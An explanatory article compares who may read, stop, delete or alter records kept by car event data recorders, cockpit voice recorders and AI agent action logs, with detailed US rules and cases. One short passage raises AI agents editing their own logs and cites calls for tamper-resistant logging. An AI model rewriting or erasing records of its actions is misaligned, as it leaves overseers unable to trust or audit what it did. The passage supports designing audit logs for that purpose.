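# User-erasable and tamper-evident records in autonomous systems and AI agents

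## What the records are and who has a stake in them

Many machines that act partly on their own keep a log, or record, of what they sensed, decided or did, in time order. Airliners have carried cockpit sound recorders since 1966, and nearly every new car in the United States has a crash recorder. AI agents are AI models that act through tools such as email, files or payments, and the software that runs them logs each step. Most of the time nobody looks at these logs, but after an accident several people want the same one, and somebody may prefer that it did not exist. People disagree about whether a machine's owner should be free to delete its log, or to destroy the machine with the log inside. The answer may well depend on the kind of record.

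### Three kinds of recorder

A car's event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. While the car is moving, the EDR keeps the latest readings in temporary memory. If a crash passes a set severity or fires an air bag, the EDR copies those readings into permanent memory, using a capacitor for power in case the crash has cut off the battery. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, every EDR under the federal standard must store 15 data elements, including speed, throttle and whether the brake was on. NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles of model year 2021 have an EDR. The standard has so far required 5 seconds of pre-crash data, which rises to 20 in stages from September 2028 under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026). The legal definition, which CustomsMobile reprints, excludes audio and video.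 The data mainly helps crash investigators work out how the car was moving. Engineers also use it to judge whether air bags worked, and from 2010 NHTSA used it to investigate claims that Toyotas were accelerating on their own.

A large airliner carries two recorders, popularly called "black boxes", to help investigators reconstruct the events leading to an accident. NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a page from the US accident investigation board, describes both. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores sound from the flight deck, including the pilots' talk, radio traffic, and noises such as stall warnings or the landing gear coming down. Investigators can often use these sounds to work out engine speed or when a system failed. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading, and on a newly built aircraft it must store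 at least 88 of them. Manufacturers build both recorders to withstand an impact of 3,400 g and half an hour at 1,100 °C. Both have limited memory, and a full CVR overwrites its oldest sound with the newest. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), from the US aviation regulator, raises the amount of sound a CVR must hold from 2 hours to 25 on new aircraft.

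An AI agent's action log comes from the loop in which the agent runs, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes. The harness, the software that runs the agent, gives the model a list of messages containing its instructions and the user's request. The model answers with text or with a call to a tool, such as a mailbox search. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list and passes the list back to the model, repeating this until the task ends. Saving the list with timestamps produces a log. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes traces, on by default, that record each step's inputs, outputs, duration and status. One example there covers a job of 1 minute 37 seconds, in which a main agent and two helpers produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The product in Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* also logs human approvals.

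Developers built these logs mostly for their own use. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and finds that the logs are used for debugging, evaluating performance, monitoring and diagnosing failures. Some logs also contain the model's written reasoning, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats as especially important because it often reveals an agent's intent before the agent acts.

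The difference in content matters for privacy because an EDR stores numbers about a car, while an agent's log can store whatever the agent touched. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that anything passing through a tool ends up in a transcript on their disk, including file contents and any password that a command prints. Such a log may reveal more than anything an EDR holds, and no one designed it for accident investigation.

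### The parties, in two cases

Suppose a leased car with driver assistance, software that can steer and brake while the driver stays responsible, hits a cyclist and then a wall. The first collision alone might not reach the EDR's threshold, because a bicycle is so light next to a car. But hitting the wall sets off an air bag, so the EDR stores the event. The car has also sent camera and sensor data to the carmaker's servers.

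The leasing company owns the car but was nowhere near it. The driver does not own the car, but the record might clear or convict her. The carmaker wrote the assistance software and has its own interest in whether that software was steering. The cyclist owns nothing in the car, but he appears in the camera data and his claim may depend on it. Records from automated vehicles commonly involve several parties in this way. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) lists what such a car collects, including data about the owner, readings from the car's own sensors, and data from other vehicles, roadside units and pedestrians. The cameras alone generate 20 to 40 megabytes a second.

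In the second case, a woman runs an AI agent on her home computer. It reads her email and can make payments. Agents like this are already common. Pirch and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, can work across its owner's files, email, calendar and other accounts. The woman asks her agent to send her lawyer a confidential file about another person, but it sends the file to someone else. The person described in the file knows nothing about any of this.

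| Party | Meaning | Leased car | Household agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person or firm with legal title to the system | Leasing company | The woman |
| Operator | The person or firm running the system at the time | Driver | The woman |
| Manufacturer or provider | The firm that built the system or supplies the service behind it | Carmaker | Developers of the harness; the company supplying the AI model |
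| Custodian | Whoever holds the stored copy and can in practice keep or delete it | Whoever has the wreck, for the EDR; the carmaker, for uploaded data | The woman, for the log at home; the model company, for any copy it keeps |
| Data subject | A person whom the record describes | Driver, cyclist, passers-by | The woman, people who write to her, the person in the file |
| Investigator | Whoever has the task of finding out what happened | Police, a safety agency, an insurer's expert | A privacy regulator, a security specialist |
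| Court | The body that decides who is liable | A court hearing the cyclist's claim | A court hearing a claim over the leaked file |

The custodian is the easiest of these parties to overlook. Owning the car does not give a leasing company access to the carmaker's server, and after the wreck is towed, the custodian of the EDR may be a salvage yard with no stake in the matter.

Insurers also have a stake in these records. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports a proposal from researchers, developers, insurers and officials to put a black box in every autonomous system, even robot lawnmowers. The group expected pressure to come from insurers, who want to know a risk before they cover it, from courts, which need a data trail to assign liability, and from customers. It did not ask for a government mandate. It also wanted companies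 to publish their black box data, which may conflict with the interests of the people the data describes.

### Five powers inside the word "control"

An owner who wants control of a record may want to read it, stop the recording, delete what has been recorded, alter it, or destroy the machine. A party can have one of these powers without the others.

Reading a record does not change it. NHTSA notes that downloading data from an EDR leaves the original in the unit's memory unchanged, and it requires carmakers to make a download tool commercially available. Whatever the rule on deletion, the right to read a record can be given to many people or only a few. After an air accident, a committee listens to the cockpit recording, usually with members from the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Congress has forbidden the NTSB to release the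 audio to the public. For AI agents, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a separate view for each role. A developer would see detailed steps and errors, while an outsider affected by the agent would see only the action involving them, the claimed basis for it, the provider responsible and the remedy.

Stopping a recording affects only what comes later, and it can preserve what was already recorded. The FAA describes flight crews who switch off the cockpit voice recorder immediately after landing so that it does not record over the sound of an incident. But if recording is turned off before an incident, an investigator may have nothing to examine. Claude Code has a setting that prevents it from writing transcripts, and a user who has enabled it has no log to delete afterwards and therefore no deletion to explain.

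Deleting a record may erase it or only hide it from the user. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs through which people use them, defines *session delete* as removing a session from the user's list. Each developer decides whether to erase the data too, since some may have to keep it for audits. Deletion can also be automatic. Claude Code deletes most local transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the period. People with no right to the data may also be able to delete it. In comments to NHTSA, a group from the engineering body IEEE warned that outsiders could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and delete or copy what the recorder had stored.

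Alteration is a different harm from deletion, because a reader who finds a gap has reason to ask about it, while a well-made false entry gives no warning. Claude Code's transcripts are plain text protected only by the operating system's file permissions, so a user who can write to the file can change earlier entries. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* explains that OpenClaw keeps an append-only transcript, meaning that the software adds new entries without changing old ones. But the database is on the machine that runs the agent, so someone with full access to that machine can get at the file without going through OpenClaw.

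The agent may also be able to edit the records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. The reason, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), is that a record the agent can rewrite afterwards is self-report, however detailed it is.

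Destroying the machine destroys the records stored only inside it, but not those held elsewhere. The federal standard requires EDR data to survive certain crash tests, but not a scrapyard crusher. If the leasing company scraps the car, it destroys the EDR data, which it may have no means of reading, but the carmaker's copy remains. The carmaker can erase that copy without touching the car. The same is true of software. For business customers of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps its own copy for a standard period of 30 days, separate from the transcripts on the user's computer, so wiping the computer does not delete Anthropic's copy.

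### Erasable, tamper-evident, tamper-resistant

A user-erasable log is one that the owner or operator can delete without anyone else's consent. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable but does not necessarily prevent them. A tamper-resistant log is difficult to change, whether or not a change would be detectable.

A record can be both user-erasable and tamper-evident. It is user-erasable if its user may remove entries, and tamper-evident if others can tell afterwards that an entry was removed. For example, the owner of a bound notebook with numbered pages can tear out page 40 and burn it. No one can read that page again, but the jump from 39 to 41 shows that it is missing. Locking the notebook in a vault would make it tamper-resistant, but if the pages had no numbers, someone with a key to the vault could still take one out unnoticed.

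An OpenClaw owner can delete a session whenever she likes, but ordinary deletion leaves evidence of the erasure. According to OpenClaw's *Sessions*, it removes the live session and leaves an archive file with "deleted" and the time in its name, while deleting an "incognito" session leaves no archive. The ordinary archive still contains the transcript, so the deletion removes less than the owner might suppose. The archive is also on her own computer, so she can delete it too. Evidence of an erasure is more reliable when the person who did the erasing doesn't control it, which is why some designs give an outsider a short cryptographic summary of the log.

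According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, US rules give broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, two ways to keep electronic records. A firm may use tamper-resistant storage, which accepts each entry once and never lets it change. Or it may keep an audit trail from which it can recreate any original that someone has modified or deleted. The audit trail goes beyond tamper evidence because it lets the firm recover the original content as well as detect the change. Deleting a record therefore doesn't erase it for an owner who wants privacy, because the firm can still recreate it.

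A user-erasable log gives no one else a veto over its deletion. In the household case, after the file went astray, the log holds private mail that the woman has good reason to keep from strangers. It may also be the best evidence of whether she approved the wrong address or the agent chose it, which matters to the person described in the file. The rules could let her delete the log on her own, let her delete it only in a way that leaves proof that something was there, or require someone else's consent. The leasing company faces the same choice of rules when it decides what to do with the wreck.

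## Erasing a record: the cockpit voice recorder

Some airliners have a button in the cockpit that erases the cockpit voice recorder (CVR), and US regulations have long allowed pilots to use it. This is an unusual division of power, because the airline owns the recorder but the people whose voices are on it can erase it. US accident investigators, however, have complained mainly about overwriting. The lost recordings they have counted disappeared because the recorder kept running after the event and replaced the old sound with new.

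### Voices and measurements

The rules on erasing flight data recorders are stricter. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, an airline must keep an airplane's flight data until the airplane has operated for at least 25 hours. The airline may erase only the oldest data, up to one hour in total, and only to test the recorder.

An airspeed reading may show that a pilot made a mistake, but a cockpit voice recorder (CVR) can also reveal her opinions, such as what she thinks of her employer. FAA's *Airworthiness and Operational Approval of Cockpit Voice Recorder Systems* (2024), a guidance document, lists four channels for an airplane's CVR: one for each of the two pilots' stations, one for a microphone in the cockpit itself, and one for the passenger loudspeaker and any third or fourth crew member. The cockpit microphone is usually on the overhead panel between the pilots, so it picks up whatever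 they say to each other. The CVR must also record for longer than the flight data recorder. It runs from the checklist before the flight to the final checklist after it, while the flight data recorder need only run from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll.

Investigators want to hear the pilots' conversation because flight data shows what the aircraft did but often not why. According to the FAA, the audio lets them examine whether the crew followed procedures, how they made decisions, and whether they were distracted, tired or overloaded. Pilots have good reason not to want their employers to hear the same recordings.

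### Overwriting, deletion and failure to preserve

Overwriting happens automatically once the recorder is full. A two-hour CVR that has run for two hours and one minute has lost its first minute of sound without anyone deciding to delete it. Deletion by the crew is deliberate. A failure to preserve falls between the two, because the recorder overwrites the sound automatically but someone could have cut its power first and didn't. More memory delays overwriting and gives people more time to preserve a recording, but it doesn't prevent a pilot from pressing the erase button.

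Overwriting is a particular problem for near misses. A bad crash usually cuts the aircraft's electrical power, which stops the CVR and preserves the last two hours of sound. After a near miss, the crew lands normally, and the aircraft may soon fly again with the recorder running.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The cabin rapidly lost pressure, and seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The crew returned to Portland, but nobody cut the recorder's power in time to save the recording. According to the FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), the NTSB concluded that the airline's procedures for preserving the recording were ineffective and that the investigation lost critical information. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Issues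 New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*, reports that the loss made it harder to investigate communication difficulties among the crew.

In July 2025 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require operators to add steps for saving CVR recordings to their procedures and checklists for pilots and ground staff. The FAA responded a year later with a voluntary safety alert. The alert recommends that operators check that their manuals include an instruction to pull the CVR's circuit breaker after a reportable event. It also suggests putting the instruction in the flight, maintenance and dispatch manuals so that someone is more likely to pull the breaker.

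Pulling the breaker is a manual event lock, a rule or mechanism that stops a recorder from overwriting a record after a defined event. It works only if somebody realises the event was reportable before the recorder overwrites the sound.

### How the erase function works

Pressing the erase button in flight should have no effect. The relevant standard is ED-112, a specification for crash-protected recorders from EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics. *CVR Erase Function* (2015), a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, quotes the standard's clause on "bulk erase". Under that clause, the wiring must prevent erasure unless at least two conditions besides the button press are met, and one of them should involve the parking brake wherever practicable. Designers must also minimise the chance that an accident alone triggers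 the erase function.

If the conditions are met and a pilot presses the button, the recorder must alter the recording so that nobody can retrieve it by normal replay, meaning replay on the ordinary equipment that aircraft builders use in their laboratories. A designer can meet this requirement by deleting only the information that the equipment needs to find the sound. IFALPA compares the result to a quick format of a hard drive, after which the drive looks empty although most of its contents are still on it.

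Investigators may then try what the standard calls non-normal replay, the special techniques that recorder manufacturers and accident authorities have for getting data out of badly damaged recorders. The erase button can therefore keep a conversation from the airline while leaving it recoverable in an official investigation.

Recovery isn't guaranteed, though. Under the standard, deleting the access information is only one acceptable method, so a design that destroyed the sound itself might also comply. The standard also allows investigators to retrieve data only "if available". As with a reformatted drive, the hidden sound would presumably last only until the recorder recorded over it. The FAA's guidance makes recovery more likely. Equipment made after December 19, 2013 must meet a newer version of the standard, ED-112A. An applicant who doesn't rely on the FAA's own technical standard for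 recorders should describe the bulk erase function when seeking approval and supply the information or tools needed to recover data from individual memory chips.

US operating rules also limit erasure by the age of the sound. The general rule, 14 CFR 91.609(f), permits a CVR with a feature that can erase sound recorded more than 15 minutes earlier, at any time while the recorder is operating (Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*). The limit is 30 minutes for airlines under part 121 and for large aircraft under part 125 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Cockpit voice recorders*). For charter and commuter flights under part 135, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) had both limits, depending on the aircraft.

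These limits make more sense for the first CVRs, which held only 30 minutes of sound. A 30-minute limit left a crew with nothing to erase, because the recorder had already overwritten anything older. The limits fit less well with bulk erase. The ED-112 clause covers making "the recording" unavailable, with no exception for the last 15 or 30 minutes. A crew that wiped the whole recording straight after parking would seem to remove some sound that the US rules don't let them erase.

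### What the operator must keep after an accident

The main limit on erasure after an accident is a preservation duty, a legal duty to stop deleting relevant records. Under Code of Federal Regulations section 91.609(g), if an accident or occurrence ends the flight and must be reported to the NTSB immediately, the operator must keep the recorded information for at least 60 days, or longer if the FAA or the NTSB asks. Part 125 has the same rule.

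The same paragraph limits how the FAA may use the recording. Investigators may use it to help determine the cause, but the FAA doesn't use it in any civil penalty or certificate action (a fine or a move against someone's licence). In effect, pilots accept being recorded at work, and the FAA gives up one of the most obvious uses of the recording.

The 60-day duty doesn't help if the recorder has already overwritten the sound, and it applies only if the event results in the termination of the flight. If a crew has a serious scare but continues to the planned destination, it isn't clear that the duty applies, although the NTSB has its own rules on preserving wreckage and records.

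Some aircraft also have an automatic lock. The design rule for transport helicopters in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a way to stop the recorder and disable every erase feature within 10 minutes after a crash impact. This protects the recording from being overwritten or erased by a surviving crew member. A near miss wouldn't trigger the lock because it involves no impact.

In Section 366 of *Public Law 118–63* (2024), which reauthorised the FAA, the U.S. Congress gave the agency until May 2027 to update its rules to prevent, as far as practicable, anyone from deliberately erasing or tampering with CVR data after an event reportable to the NTSB. The section refers to existing civil and criminal penalties. Unlike the 60-day duty, this instruction applies whether or not the event ended the flight. The FAA's February 2026 rule extending CVR recording time doesn't include these changes.

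### From two hours to 25

The campaign for longer recordings grew out of a near miss in San Francisco. In July 2017 air traffic control cleared an Air Canada Airbus A320 to land on a runway, but the crew lined up with a taxiway beside it. The aircraft descended to 100 feet above the ground and flew over two airplanes on the taxiway before it began to climb.

The recorder overwrote the audio before Air Canada's officials learned how serious the event had been. The NTSB still identified several serious safety issues, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions, worked together or perceived what was in front of them. With the recording, investigators could have heard what the pilots said on the approach and after they abandoned the landing, and looked for signs of fatigue. In October 2018 the NTSB recommended that new aircraft carry CVRs that hold 25 hours of audio.

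The FAA cites an NTSB report that lists 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which CVRs were overwritten. In January 2024 the NTSB wrote that overwriting had hampered at least 14 more investigations since 2018, including those of the Alaska Airlines accident and seven serious runway incursions in 2023. In a runway incursion, an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway where it should not be.

The rate therefore rose from about one case a year to nearly three. The increase may come from more runway incursions or closer attention to them, since the recorders hadn't become worse. The FAA estimates that it receives recorder data in about 75 investigations a year. If the two counts cover similar events, overwriting affected perhaps one investigation in thirty. The share is small, but the missing recordings came from events such as near collisions, where the crew's understanding of the situation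 may be the most important evidence.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for large commercial aircraft built from 2021, and the European Union has a similar requirement. The United States followed in 2024, when Congress made 25 hours compulsory for US airliners. The FAA's rule of February 2, 2026 extended the requirement to other new aircraft that must carry a CVR. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* sets out the dates.

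| Aircraft | When it needs a 25-hour CVR |
|---|---|
| New airliners, and new airline-type aircraft with 30 or more seats | If built on or after May 16, 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 59,525 pounds or more, with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below that weight | If built on or after February 2, 2029 |
| Existing airliners, and existing airline-type aircraft with 30 or more seats | By May 16, 2030 |

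The longer recorder adds little to the price of a new aircraft. The FAA found that it costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. The FAA estimated the total cost at $69.7 million over 20 years, or $6.6 million a year, at a 7 percent discount rate. Refitting existing aircraft costs much more because the owner has to buy a whole recorder. At $25,000 each, new CVRs for the estimated 23,273 existing aircraft would cost about $582 million before installation.

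The NTSB and 19 other commenters objected that the FAA's proposal didn't require refitting aircraft already in service. The FAA left refitting out of its final rule anyway, partly because of the cost and partly because Congress had by then ordered it for airliners. The law itself sets the 2030 deadline, which the FAA can enforce without writing another rule. The deadline doesn't cover smaller business aircraft already in service, which can keep flying with two-hour recorders.

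The new 25-hour recorders seem sufficient to preserve a single flight, or any event that someone reports promptly. Thurber (2026), in *FAA Safety Alert Recommends Aircraft Operators Save CVR Recordings*, expects that lost recordings shouldn't be a problem on aircraft that have them, but a busy airliner can run for 25 hours in two or three days. The FAA describes incidents on the first leg of a journey that nobody reported until the aircraft had flown several more. Longer recording gives people more time to notice what happened, but the recorder can still overwrite the evidence if they take too long to pull its circuit breaker.

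The erase provisions remain in place. The February rule changed only the paragraphs on how much sound a recorder must retain, and FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction* (2026), published in May, fixed wording and numbering. The June 2026 text of section 91.609 contains both the 15-minute erase clause and the new requirement to retain 25 hours, and the amended part 125 keeps its 30-minute clause.

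The two provisions can coexist if the retention paragraph governs what the recorder must be able to hold and the erase clause governs what someone may then remove. The 15-minute erase clause allowed someone to erase up to 1 hour and 45 minutes of sound from a two-hour recorder, and now allows them to erase up to 24 hours and 45 minutes from a 25-hour recorder.

### An event ten minutes into a five-hour flight

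Suppose an airliner has a close call with another aircraft ten minutes after takeoff. The crew carries on to the destination, lands after five hours, and shuts down the recorder ten minutes later.

| | Nobody presses the button | The crew presses it after parking |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour recorder | The CVR overwrites the event 2 hours 10 minutes after takeoff. The last two hours of sound remain. | The event has already gone. Normal replay no longer recovers the last two hours either. |
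| 25-hour recorder | The CVR holds the whole flight, and keeps the event for another 20 hours of running. | Normal replay recovers neither the event nor anything from earlier flights. Investigators may still recover the sound by special techniques. |

With the two-hour recorder, the button doesn't affect the evidence about the close call. Following the FAA's advice to pull the circuit breaker doesn't either, if the crew waits until after landing. To save the sound, they would have to stop the recorder in flight, but the regulations require it to run until the final checklist. Better procedures could have saved the Alaska Airlines recording because that aircraft was soon back on the ground, but only a larger memory would help on this flight.

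With the 25-hour recorder, the recording survives unless someone erases it. The FAA's operating rules don't clearly forbid erasing it. The recording of the close call is almost five hours old, well beyond the 30-minute limit for airlines, and the 60-day duty, read literally, doesn't apply because the event didn't end the flight. The NTSB's preservation rules may forbid the erasure if the event was reportable. The rule that Congress ordered for 2027 should settle the matter for reportable events.

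### The pilots' objections

The FAA received 114 submissions on its 25-hour proposal, and 37 commenters raised concerns about flight crews' privacy. They feared that recordings would be leaked or used to discipline or prosecute pilots, and that pilots would speak less freely in the cockpit. Pilots had already taken these concerns to Congress. ALPA (2024), a US airline pilots' union, lists CVR protections among its aims for the 2024 law.

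IFALPA points out that the media published CVR recordings from American Airlines flight 965 and GOL flight 1907, and that airline staff have listened to crews' conversations for internal purposes. The FAA replied that nobody had reported it misusing a recording or passing one to unauthorised people, but the pilots were also worried about misuse by others.

IFALPA argues that erasing conversations after an uneventful flight protects against misuse. The erase button is much more useful against one misuse IFALPA describes, an airline listening to an ordinary flight, than against leaks of crash recordings. Flights 965 and 1907 were both fatal crashes, and no one proposes that crews should erase those recordings, so the button couldn't have prevented either leak. It also couldn't prevent a newer kind of misuse. FLYING Magazine's *Aviation Safety* reports that the NTSB blocked public access to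 its investigation files after people used AI to turn crash transcripts into imitations of the cockpit audio from a UPS accident.

The FAA answered concerns about discipline by pointing to the ban on using recordings in its own penalty and certificate cases. Its answer about use by anyone else was weaker. It said that it returns the recorder to the owner or operator after an investigation and doesn't regulate what they then do with the recording, and it told pilots to take their concerns to "the operators that own the CVRs". The FAA concluded that the safety benefit outweighed the loss of privacy, but it considered only the data under its own control.

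Pilots have more protection than this reply suggests. In the 2024 law, the U.S. Congress also barred airlines and other operators of aircraft with 30 or more seats from using a CVR recording in disciplinary proceedings against a flight crew member, although a manager who has heard a recording may still be influenced by it. The ban doesn't cover operators of small business jets, even though the FAA's rule also requires 25-hour recorders in their new aircraft.

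Neither the FAA nor Congress has removed the risk of prosecution. The Independent Pilots Association, another union, argued that some countries use CVR data to treat accidents as crimes, contrary to international standards. The 2024 law instructs the FAA to restrict who may use the data, but it permits their use in criminal investigations, so a pilot's recorded words could still help to convict her.

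The worry that pilots will talk less freely is about safety as well as privacy. Airlines train crews to speak up, share doubts and challenge each other, a practice known as crew resource management. The Teamsters union and four individual commenters warned that pilots who expect their employer to misread a conversation may censor themselves, and that this could lead to accidents. This is plausible, but the FAA's account of their comments contains no measurements to support it. A two-hour recorder already captures all of a short flight, so if recording makes pilots talk less freely, much of that effect should exist now.

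Three commenters objected that a 25-hour recorder would expose crews to scrutiny over earlier, unrelated flights. Several crews may fly the same airliner in that time, and if the last flight had an accident, investigators would have all of their conversations. A crew can avoid this by pressing the erase button after an uneventful flight, which is how IFALPA wants pilots to use it.

But a bulk erase wipes everything on the recorder, including earlier crews' flights. After a long flight, a two-hour recorder held only the current crew's voices, but a 25-hour recorder may also hold those of earlier crews. If an earlier crew had a close call that morning and hasn't yet reported it, a later crew could erase the evidence without the earlier crew's consent and without knowing it was there.

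## Owning a record: the event data recorder in a car

Pilots can erase a cockpit recording that belongs to their airline. By contrast, US law makes the data in a car's event data recorder (EDR) the property of the car's owner, but the federal standard doesn't give her any way to erase it. After an air bag fires, the standard requires the recorder to lock the data.

### From temporary memory to a locked record

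While the car is moving, an EDR keeps overwriting a block of temporary memory the size of one crash record. It copies the block into permanent memory if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an air bag or another single-use restraint fires.

If a frontal air bag fires, 49 CFR 563.9 requires the EDR to store the data and lock that part of its memory against overwriting. The same applies to side and curtain air bags if the EDR records sideways changes in speed. The lock is automatic, so no one has to remember to pull a circuit breaker. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.563.9 Data capture* (2025) reprints the rule.

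Records of crashes that trigger the recorder without firing an air bag are less protected. The EDR must have room for up to two of these records. When that room is full, the carmaker may design the recorder either to overwrite one of them or to ignore the new crash. *"Black Boxes" in Passenger Vehicles* (2014), a Congressional Research Service report, also describes recorders that clear such a record after the driver has started the car 250 times, or about 60 days of normal use, so an owner may be able to erase the record of a minor crash just by continuing to drive.

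It is less clear whether anyone can delete a locked record. The federal rule requires a lock against overwriting but doesn't mention deliberate deletion. The Congressional Research Service went further, writing that nobody can erase or alter crash data once the EDR has stored it. But many EDRs use flash memory, which NHTSA describes as memory that can be electrically erased and reprogrammed, so someone with the right equipment might be able to clear a locked record. An ordinary owner has no such equipment, and the commercial download tool only reads the data.

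### Impacts that leave no record

The 8 km/h threshold is high for a collision with a person. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two briefly move together, the car slows by only about 2.4 km/h. The car would have to be travelling at nearly 170 km/h for the impact alone to trigger the recorder. Emergency braking wouldn't trigger it either, since a change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds is about 1.5 g and ordinary tyres allow only about 1 g on a dry road.

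When NHTSA proposed longer recordings in 2022, one member of the public pointed out that the threshold may miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger the recorder. NHTSA replied that the trigger was outside the scope of its proposal and that it might consider changes later.

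Some recorders have captured collisions with pedestrians. Harper's *Automobile Event Data Recorders, and the Future of the Fourth Amendment* describes a New York case, *People v. Christmann*, in which a state trooper downloaded the data from a car that had just killed a pedestrian. The data showed the car travelling at 38 mph in a 30 mph zone. The court ruled in 2004, before the federal standard existed, so the case is little evidence of what a current EDR would keep. An injured pedestrian today may have no EDR evidence even if nobody deleted any data.

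### What the Driver Privacy Act gives the owner

The Driver Privacy Act, which Congress enacted in December 2015 as part of a larger transport law, gives ownership of EDR data to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. So if the driver in the leased-car example signed the lease herself, she owns the crash data, although the leasing company owns the car and the recorder. The text is in the U.S. Senate's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), the bill as a Senate committee reported it.

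Nobody else may access the data unless one of five exceptions applies:

- A court or an administrative authority authorises the retrieval.
- The owner or lessee consents, which she can do by agreeing to a subscription service that explains how it will retrieve and use the data.
- Federal safety officials retrieve it for an authorised investigation or inspection and don't disclose who the owner is.
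- Somebody needs it to decide on or assist an emergency medical response.
- Researchers use it to study traffic safety, again without identifying the owner or the car.

All of this concerns reading the data. The bill has no provision on erasing it, altering it or destroying the recorder.

An owner could argue that she may erase the data, because people may generally destroy what they own and Congress called the data her property without requiring her to keep it. However, the section's heading refers to limits on "data retrieval", which suggests that Congress used ownership to settle whose consent is needed to read the data. That seems the better account of Congress's purpose, but it doesn't take away any right to destroy the data that an owner would otherwise have, so the Act leaves the question to other law.

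Ownership also doesn't reliably protect the driver, because it passes to whoever next owns the car. The Congressional Research Service notes that some insurance policies transfer the data, or the whole vehicle, to the insurer after a large claim. A driver who gives up her wrecked car for a payment may also give up the record of her driving, and the new owner can then consent to its retrieval.

Even reading the data is difficult for most owners. In 2014 a download kit cost about $2,800, and its user needed training to interpret the results. Harper gives a price of $7,300 for a more recent kit. An owner can pay a consultant to do the work, but in practice the Act is more useful for stopping other people from reading the data than for helping her read it.

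### Keeping the police out

When owners want to keep someone from reading the recorder, it is often the police. Harper cites a 2009 survey of Texas police departments, which found that they downloaded EDR data in 66 percent of fatal or possibly fatal crashes and 41 percent of crashes with serious injuries.

Courts have disagreed about whether such a download is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a warrant. Harper counts six appellate opinions from five states. Four treated the download as a search and two didn't, and Georgia's highest court reversed one of those two in 2019.

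The courts disagree partly about how private the data is. In *People v. Diaz*, a California court reasoned that a driver can't expect privacy in her speed and braking because anyone on the road can observe them. In *State v. Worsham*, by contrast, a Florida court reasoned that the device records constantly, that its data is hard to extract, and that not all of it is visible from outside. It also cited the Driver Privacy Act. The California court has a point about any single reading, but a bystander couldn't have reported the car's speed at every half-second before the crash, which is why the police want the recorder.

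Worsham was the driver in a high-speed crash that killed his passenger. The police impounded the car and downloaded its data twelve days later without a warrant, and the court barred the prosecution from using it. For that trial, the ruling had much the same effect as erasing the data. But the record still existed, and the police could have used it if they had gotten a warrant first.

### State laws against deletion

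At least two states directly restrict deletion, even by owners. The law in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Motor Vehicle Event Data Recorders* lets a car's registered owner retrieve the data freely. But after a crash that causes death or serious injury, no one may knowingly delete the data or destroy the recorder until a police officer has had a reasonable time to get a search warrant.

New Jersey's ban on deletion lasts longer and covers more crashes. Nobody may knowingly delete the data within two years of a crash that injured or killed someone, and the civil penalty is $5,000 (Justia, *Alteration, deletion of certain data prohibited; violations, penalties*, 2019). The law exempts automatic overwriting during normal driving. It also presumes, unless someone proves otherwise, that a scrapyard didn't know about the crash. The definition in the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 60* includes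 many of a car's built-in recording devices but leaves out dashboard cameras and phones. An owner who wiped her dashcam would not break this law, although the video might show more than the EDR.

In both states, an owner can have full rights to read a record and still be forbidden to delete it. The bans suggest that legislators thought deletion was possible and that an owner might otherwise be free to do it. Connecticut's ban ends once the police have had a chance to obtain the data. Neither ban applies after a crash that causes only property damage, so an owner who found a way to clear the recorder would then be bound only by more general duties to preserve evidence.

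### The bill that would have let owners stop the recording

Some members of Congress wanted owners to control what the EDR recorded. H.R. 2414, which Representative Michael Capuano introduced in 2013, would have banned the sale of new cars after 2015 unless they gave owners that control. It would also have made the data the owner's property and required a window sticker disclosing the recorder. Capuano had introduced similar bills since 2004. H.R. 2414 was still in committee in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service, and never became law. The Driver Privacy Act, passed in 2015, made the data the owner's property but did not let the owner control recording.

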